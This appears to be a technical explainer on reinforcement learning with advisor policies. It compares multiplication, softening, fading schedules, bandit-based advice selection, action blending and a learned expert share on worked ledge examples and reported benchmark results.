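Suppose the ledge advisor always walked slowly, giving walking fast a probability of zero. With multiplication, the agent would never walk fast and would earn 1 per attempt instead of 3. A shield with an accurate model would allow walking fast from the first attempt. SOOPER might first need experience of intermediate speeds, and if the only choices were slow, fast and jump, it might never learn enough to allow walking fast. The Golden Handcuffs agent, with a large enough $L$, would wait for a mentor to walk fast first.

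Multiplication has the advantage that an advisor can bar the jump without a model of the environment. The other methods could allow the jump if their predictions were wrong. A designer who is certain that some actions are dangerous can bar those outright and use a takeover test for the rest.

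## How the agent comes to outperform its advisor

The ledge advisor earns 1.2 per attempt, while a robot that always walks fast earns 3. For the agent to close this gap, the advisor must allow the better action, the agent must try it often enough, and the learner must rate it higher based on the results.

Many studies of advisors report how quickly a learner reaches a certain score, or how its final score compares with that of a learner without an advisor, rather than the gap between the learner and its advisor. An advisor can shorten training without raising the final score. In the compressor study, for instance, sixteen advisors helped mainly at the start, and every group finished at about the same level.

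### Waiting for the better action

A fresh learner leaves the advisor's probabilities unchanged, so the agent walks fast on one attempt in ten. On average it first does so on the tenth attempt. The chance of no fast attempts in the first ten is 35%, and it drops below 1% after 44 attempts.

Improvements that need several unusual actions take much longer to find. Suppose a shortcut helps only if the robot departs from the advisor's habits $k$ times in a row, and the advisor gives each departure a probability of 0.1. With an undecided learner, the robot completes the shortcut about once in $10^k$ attempts, or once in 1,000 for three departures and once in 100,000 for five. The five-step fall from the platform was rare for the same reason, since an advisor makes long sequences of unusual actions unlikely whether they are useful or harmful.

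The wait can also grow during training, because the learner comes to avoid a shortcut's first steps if every unfinished attempt wastes time. When there are two actions at each step and the learner lowers its own departure probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the executed probability falls from 1/10 to 1/37. Three departures in a row then happen about once in 50,000 attempts. A small reward for each completed part of the shortcut would prevent this by letting the agent learn one departure at a time.

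Rewards that vary by chance make the better action harder to recognise. Suppose walking fast earned 12 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which still averages 3. Three times out of four, the first fast attempt would earn nothing, and the learner would rate walking fast below walking slowly. If it then explored by giving walking fast and jumping a probability of 0.05 each, it would walk fast again about once in 20 attempts without the advisor, but only about once in 163 with it.

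### What a permanent advisor costs

The agent outperforms the advisor as soon as the learner favours walking fast even slightly. If the learner favours fast over slow by $r$ to 1, the agent's average reward is

$$1 + \frac{2r}{r+9}$$

At $r = 2$ the average is 1.36, already above the advisor's 1.2. The trained learner from the earlier examples, with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, has $r = 18$, which gives an average of 2.33. To average 2.9, the learner would need $r = 171$. If the advisor only barred jumping and had no preference between the two speeds, $r = 19$ would be enough.

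Even with the original advisor, a learner that keeps concentrating its policy will eventually get close to 3, but not if it always reserves some probability for exploration. The trained learner loses 0.67 per attempt compared with always walking fast, and this loss continues as long as the advisor and the exploration remain. Removing the advisor would make the learner do worse, because it still sometimes jumps.

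### Softening the advice

A simple way to weaken an advisor is to add a constant $c$ to each of its probabilities before multiplying:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_L(a \mid s)\,\big(\pi_A(a \mid s) + c\big)$$

With $c = 1$, the ledge advisor's weights become 1.9, 1.1 and 1. A fresh learner then walks slowly with probability 0.475 and walks fast with probability 0.275, nearly three times as often as before, but it also jumps with probability 0.25. Adding the constant only to the actions the advisor allows prevents these jumps.

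| Advisor's weights for slow, fast, jump | Fresh learner's chance of jumping | Fresh learner's average | Trained learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 (original) | 0 | 1.20 | 2.33 |
| 1.9, 1.1, 1 (1 added to every action) | 0.25 | -11.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.9, 1.1, 0 (1 added to allowed actions) | 0 | 1.73 | 2.82 |
| 1, 1, 0 (no preference between speeds) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.89 |

Adding 1 to each of the advisor's probabilities ensures that no action has more than twice the weight of another, so a learner needs only a 2-to-1 preference to cancel even the most confident advice. In the earlier case, where the advisor gives a useless action 0.99 and the useful one 0.01, a fresh learner would now take about three attempts on average to try the useful action, instead of 100. The change also weakens good advice. If the advisor gave the right action 0.99, a fresh learner would now choose it only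 66% of the time.

### Old policies in new surroundings

Plisnier and colleagues used this softening in the five-rooms experiment mentioned in the first section. The experiment used two 20-by-18 grids of rooms. The agent earned 100 for reaching the corner opposite its starting point and lost 1 in every other cell. The shortest route took 35 steps and earned 65. They trained a policy in the first grid until its choices were almost deterministic, then froze it, added 1 to each of its probabilities and used it to advise a new learner in the second grid, where two doors had moved. The advisor's preferred direction had a weight of about 2 and the other three directions about 1 each, so the new learner at first went in the preferred direction about 40% of the time.

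The advised learner improved much faster than a fresh learner without advice. A copy of the old policy that continued training in the second grid had great difficulty adjusting, probably because a nearly deterministic policy rarely tries another direction. The paper reports these results in words and a graph, but it doesn't compare the learner with the frozen policy acting alone, so they show faster learning but not whether the learner outperformed its advisor.

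Softening was harmless here because a wrong move lost only one point. On the table, it would have made the backup policy's turn command only a preference, and an untrained learner at the edge would have driven forward a quarter of the time.

In the experiment with different sensors described earlier, the advisor drove almost perfectly using proximity sensors, while the learner had only a camera. The robot earned 1 for accelerating both motors and lost 1 when it came within 10 centimetres of a wall. In the version based on imitation, each update moved the learner's policy about 3% of the way towards the combined policy and 5% of the way towards the actions its critics preferred. The mixed version moved it only about 1% of the way towards the combined policy, but also multiplied the policies when the robot acted.

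Since multiplying alone did best, Plisnier and colleagues suggest that letting the advisor also influence the update can do harm. The comparison slightly favours multiplication, because it improves the robot's behaviour at once, whereas imitation has to change the learner first. The advised robot performed much better than a camera robot that learned alone, so the benefit went beyond a faster start. But the paper doesn't claim that the robot beat its advisor. The advisor also needed its proximity sensors throughout training. A robot without those sensors would have to work without the advisor, and the paper reports no test with the advisor switched off.

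### Fading the advisor on a schedule

Advice is most useful at the start of training, so a designer can reduce its influence as the learner improves. In probabilistic policy reuse, a 2006 method by Fernández and Veloso, the designer does this by lowering $\psi$, the probability of following the old policy at each step. If the learner has learned that walking fast is best, the agent averages 2.1 at $\psi = 0.5$, 2.82 at $\psi = 0.1$ and 3 at $\psi = 0$. If the learner wrongly rates jumping highest, the agent jumps in half its attempts even at $\psi = 0.5$.

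Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, fade the advice within the learner's values instead. Their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, learns one set of values, $Q$, from the real rewards and another, $\Phi$, from extra rewards that express the advice. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest

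$$Q(s,a) + \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after every episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner, so it can find the best policy even if the advice was bad.

This rule is closely related to policy intersection. If a softmax turned the sum into probabilities, the result would be proportional to $e^{Q}\,(e^{\Phi})^{\xi}$, the product of two policies with the second raised to the power $\xi$. The same fade works for a frozen advisor:

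$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_L(a \mid s)\,\pi_A(a \mid s)^{\xi}$$

At $\xi = 0.5$, the ledge advisor's weights favour slow over fast by 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the trained learner averages 2.71. At $\xi = 0.1$, it averages 2.87. The jump stays barred for any positive $\xi$, because zero raised to a positive power is still zero. At $\xi = 0$, however, every action has a weight of 1, so the jump is allowed again and the average drops to 0.25. A designer can avoid this drop by fading out the advisor's preferences but keeping its zeros permanently.

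Behboudian and colleagues tested good and bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid, averaging over 50 runs. The bad advice rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Their method found the shortest route with either kind of advice. An earlier method, which converts the advice into bonus rewards that change over time, never found it with bad advice, even with more exploration. They traced this failure to an error in the earlier method's proof and corrected it, but the corrected version learned more slowly with good advice than a learner with no advice.

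The good results depended on a suitable fading speed. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of $C$ for each kind of advice and kept the best: 50 episodes for the good advice and 5 for the bad. In practice, a designer would have to know before training how good the advice was. With good advice and a suitable $C$, the method also sped up learning on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task.

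### Advice that is good enough to get stuck on

Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, use the agent's results to determine how long it follows the advice. Before each episode, the agent chooses whether to follow the advice or its own learned values. Choosing whichever has the higher average return so far, with an occasional random choice, works badly because the learner is still improving and its poor early results lower its average.

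A simulation with two options demonstrated the problem. One option, standing for the advice, gave an average reward of 0.5 throughout. The other started at zero and improved by 0.01 each time the agent chose it, up to a maximum that was 0.95 in one version. The improving option is better in the long run, but its running average passes 0.5 only after about 100 tries. An agent that picks it at random once in 20 episodes would need about 2,000 episodes to reach that point. The experiment lasted 1,000 episodes, and the simple rule stayed with the constant option.

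The same thing happened on a 20-by-20 grid where each step reduced the total reward by 0.1. Reaching the goal, in the far corner, gave a reward of 100, but the advice led east to a nearer corner that gave only 5. Following the advice earned about 3 per episode, while the shortest route to the goal would have earned about 96. The agent with the simple rule kept going to the nearer corner.

Satsangi and Behboudian proposed three replacements. The simplest tosses a coin to choose between the advice and the learner until the advice has the lower average return, then drops the advice for good. The other two forecast each choice's returns over the remaining episodes. One keeps tossing the coin until the forecasts rule out the advice, and the other picks whichever choice could plausibly do best. Both forecasting methods recovered from the misleading corner and found the goal. When the advice pointed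 directly away from the goal, it briefly misdirected the two forecasting methods, while the simplest method dropped it immediately. Mediocre advice was therefore harder to deal with than very bad advice, because it earned some return from the first episode.

The forecasts assume that a learner's returns never fall as it practises. The collapses after warm starts, described earlier, violate this assumption, so the forecasts could be badly wrong just after a learner takes over from a good policy. The coin-toss method doesn't make forecasts, but it can drop good advice after a run of bad luck.

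### Blending actions

For continuous actions, Cao (2025), in *Dynamic Action Interpolation*, averages the two policies' actions instead of combining their probabilities:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_A + \alpha\,a_L$$

The weight $\alpha$ on the learner's action rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. If the advisor sets a motor to 0.2 and the learner proposes 1.0, the motor runs at 0.4 when $\alpha$ is 0.25 and at 0.8 when $\alpha$ is 0.75. The agent can therefore reach settings the advisor would never choose, including dangerous ones. Blending the two actions can also steer a vehicle into an obstacle that both policies would avoid, the same problem that arose earlier from multiplying two Gaussians.

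Cao tested the method on four simulated robots. The advisor was a neural network trained to imitate 20 episodes from a partly trained policy, and the agent used the off-policy algorithm TD3. Each score below is an average over six runs.

| Robot | TD3 alone, 250,000 steps | With advisor, 250,000 steps | Advisor's score | TD3 alone, 1 million steps | With advisor, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
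| HalfCheetah | 3,375 | 6,306 | 3,443 | 6,653 | 9,906 |
| Ant | 1,930 | 2,896 | 2,249 | 3,420 | 4,521 |
| Walker2d | 1,732 | 2,986 | 4,032 | 3,781 | 4,080 |
| Humanoid | 349 | 1,861 | 2,164 | 2,089 | 4,646 |

After a million steps, the guided learner outscored the advisor on all four robots. Its score was roughly double the advisor's or higher on three of them, but only 1% higher on Walker2d. Cao reports an average early improvement of 160%, much of which comes from a 434% gain on Humanoid. The average for the other three was about 70%.

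The scores at a million steps are weaker evidence of a better final policy. TD3 alone had barely begun to master Humanoid by then and might have caught up with more training. The Humanoid runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2,200 in both groups.

Cao argues that the method suits any algorithm with a policy and a critic, whether on-policy or off-policy, but the experiments support this only for off-policy learning. A plain policy-gradient update would credit the learner with actions that the advisor had partly chosen. The corrected gradient was designed to remove this error.

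### Learning how much control to give the expert

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) adjusts the advisor's share of control during training. The method divides each episode into blocks of, say, 100 steps. At the start of each block, it gives control of the whole block to the advisor with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise to the learner.

To decide whether to raise or lower $\lambda$, the program compares how well the two kinds of block turn out. On the ledge, a block could be a single attempt. If the expert averages $R_A$ and the learner $R_L$, the agent's average is $\lambda R_A + (1-\lambda)R_L$, and its slope with respect to $\lambda$ is

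$$R_A - R_L$$

With an untrained learner, the slope is $1.2 - (-15.3) = 16.5$, so the expert's share rises. Once the learner always walks fast, the slope is $1.2 - 3 = -1.8$, so the share falls. In longer tasks, the program estimates this difference with the learner's own critic, so it doesn't need a separate critic for the expert's actions.

If the learner only matches the expert, the slope is zero and the expert could stay in use indefinitely. The researchers therefore penalize use of the expert by 0.3 times the standard deviation of the block results. If that standard deviation were 2, the expert would keep its share only while it was ahead by more than 0.6. Without the penalty, the expert's share was still above zero at the end of training on 13 of 25 tasks, even where the learner had caught up. With a penalty ten times higher, the expert's share fell to zero after an average of 0.6 million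 steps, often before the learner had gained much from it.

The result of a single step depends mostly on what happens afterwards, so with one-step blocks the program could hardly distinguish the two policies. Longer blocks make the difference clearer but leave fewer blocks to compare, and lengths of about 75 to 300 steps balanced the two best.

The learner is on-policy, so its policy-gradient update uses only its own blocks. On the expert's blocks, it learns to imitate the expert's actions. A moderate amount of imitation worked best on the continuous tasks. The learner made no progress on the three humanoid tasks without imitation, and too much imitation kept it near the expert's level on the task of spinning an object with a finger.

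The method doesn't make exploration safe, because the learner has full control of its own blocks and the expert's share can never exceed 0.7. On the ledge, a new learner would jump on at least 10% of attempts.

### How it compares with other guided methods

The researchers tested the method on 25 continuous control tasks and 9 grid tasks with sparse rewards, training for 20 million steps with five random seeds. Most of the experts were deliberately imperfect, earning about 60% of the best final score on average on the control tasks and 73% on the grids. All the learners used PPO. JSRL is the jump-start method described earlier. In Kickstarting, the learner always has control, and an extra term in its training objective encourages it to match the expert's choices.

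The table gives the median number of steps, in millions, that a method needed to reach 75% of the best final score on each task. It also gives the average final score as a fraction of the best.

| Method | Control: steps | Control: final score | Grids: steps | Grids: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned share | 4.8 | 0.957 | 7.8 | 0.960 |
| JSRL | 5.6 | 0.908 | 7.9 | 0.835 |
| Imitation first, then PPO | 6.1 | 0.901 | 4.3 | 0.649 |
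| Share fades over 2.5 million steps | 6.2 | 0.829 | 9.1 | 0.906 |
| Kickstarting | 9.1 | 0.794 | 16.7 | 0.775 |
| PPO alone | 10.1 | 0.784 | 20.0 | 0.336 |

No single schedule suited every task, and faster learning on the grids did not always lead to a higher final score. Imitating the expert before training was the fastest method there, but it ended with a score of zero on two of the larger mazes, where the recorded examples covered too few situations. A fade over 5 million steps gave about the same final score on the grids as one over 2.5 million, but took 12.4 million steps to reach the threshold.

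The method was slightly faster than JSRL and had moderately higher final scores, but JSRL did better on some tasks, including humanoid walking (950 against 768). The researchers had to adapt JSRL to PPO because its inventors designed it for off-policy learning, so a comparison with the original might give different results.

The guided learner's final score beat its expert's on 31 of the 34 tasks. The exceptions were swinging up a pole on a cart (661 against the expert's 693), an easy reaching task (899 against 927) and a maze with a randomly placed key and door (0.69 against 0.86). PPO alone finished ahead of the guided learner on 7 of the 25 control tasks, usually by a little. On these, the expert at most sped up early learning. The expert raised the final score most where PPO alone rarely found any reward. On a pendulum task, for example, PPO alone scored 63 and the guided learner 828.

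### An expert that never reaches the goal

The field of holes from the same study, mentioned in the first section, is an example of how little an expert needs to know. The agent pushes a small object across a 36-by-36 grid, where five walls with gaps at alternating ends force a winding route of 123 cells. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing anywhere else, and 30% of the time the ice turns its push by 90 degrees. The expert does not account for these slips and never reaches the goal.

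| Method | Reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Learned share | 98.5% |
| JSRL | 27.6% |
| Kickstarting | 3.7% |
| Imitation first, then PPO | 0% |
| PPO alone | 0% |

PPO alone never found the goal, so it never received a reward to learn from. Imitation reproduced the expert's route, including the fall at the end. The learner with the adjustable share kept the general route but steered further from the holes. Every block earns zero reward until the first success, so the measured difference and the price should be close to zero, and the expert's share should stay near its starting value of one half. This probably gave the learner time to learn the route before the expert's share began to fall.

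An agent using policy intersection could not have outperformed the same expert. The expert proposes exactly one push in each situation, so policy intersection would give every other push a probability of zero, and the agent would follow the expert into a hole each time. To outperform an expert that always fails, a learner has to take actions the expert would never take. The result comes from a single map of a simulated field, where a fall only wasted time.

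### What bad advice costs

Bad advice does the least harm when the training method withdraws it. In another test of the learned share, the expert balanced a pole using cart models of varying accuracy. The expert's share took 9.8 million steps to reach zero when the model was exact, but only 2.2 million when the model assumed a tenth of the true masses. The learner ended at about the same level with every expert except that worst one, and even then it finished above PPO alone. SOOPER's learner can also improve on a mediocre advisor, because its test depends on the advisor being safe rather than skilful.

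When the advice is permanent, a mistaken preference among actions mainly slows learning, provided the agent can keep concentrating its policy. Mistakenly giving an action zero probability does more harm, because the agent never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake and loses the full value of the barred action on every attempt. On the ledge, wrongly barring the fast walk would lose the agent 2 points per attempt indefinitely.

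One way to limit such mistakes is to let advisors state how sure they are. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, a person rates squares of an icy grid from -2 (avoid) to +2 (go there), and each rating becomes an opinion with three parts: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. The opinion then becomes a probability:

$$P = b + a\,u$$

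Here $a$ is the probability before any advice, for example 0.25 when there are four directions. If an advisor warns against a square with a disbelief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, the probability of moving there falls from 0.25 to 0.05. With a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.8, it falls only to 0.2. This weakens each piece of advice according to its uncertainty, whereas adding a constant weakens good and bad advice alike. In the study, even uncertain guidance substantially improved learning.

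This helps only with mistakes that advisors suspect they might be making. If an advisor is completely certain that a safe square is a hole, $b$ and $u$ are both zero, so $P$ is zero too. Training could still change the advice in that study, but a fixed advisor with the same false certainty would permanently keep the agent off that square.
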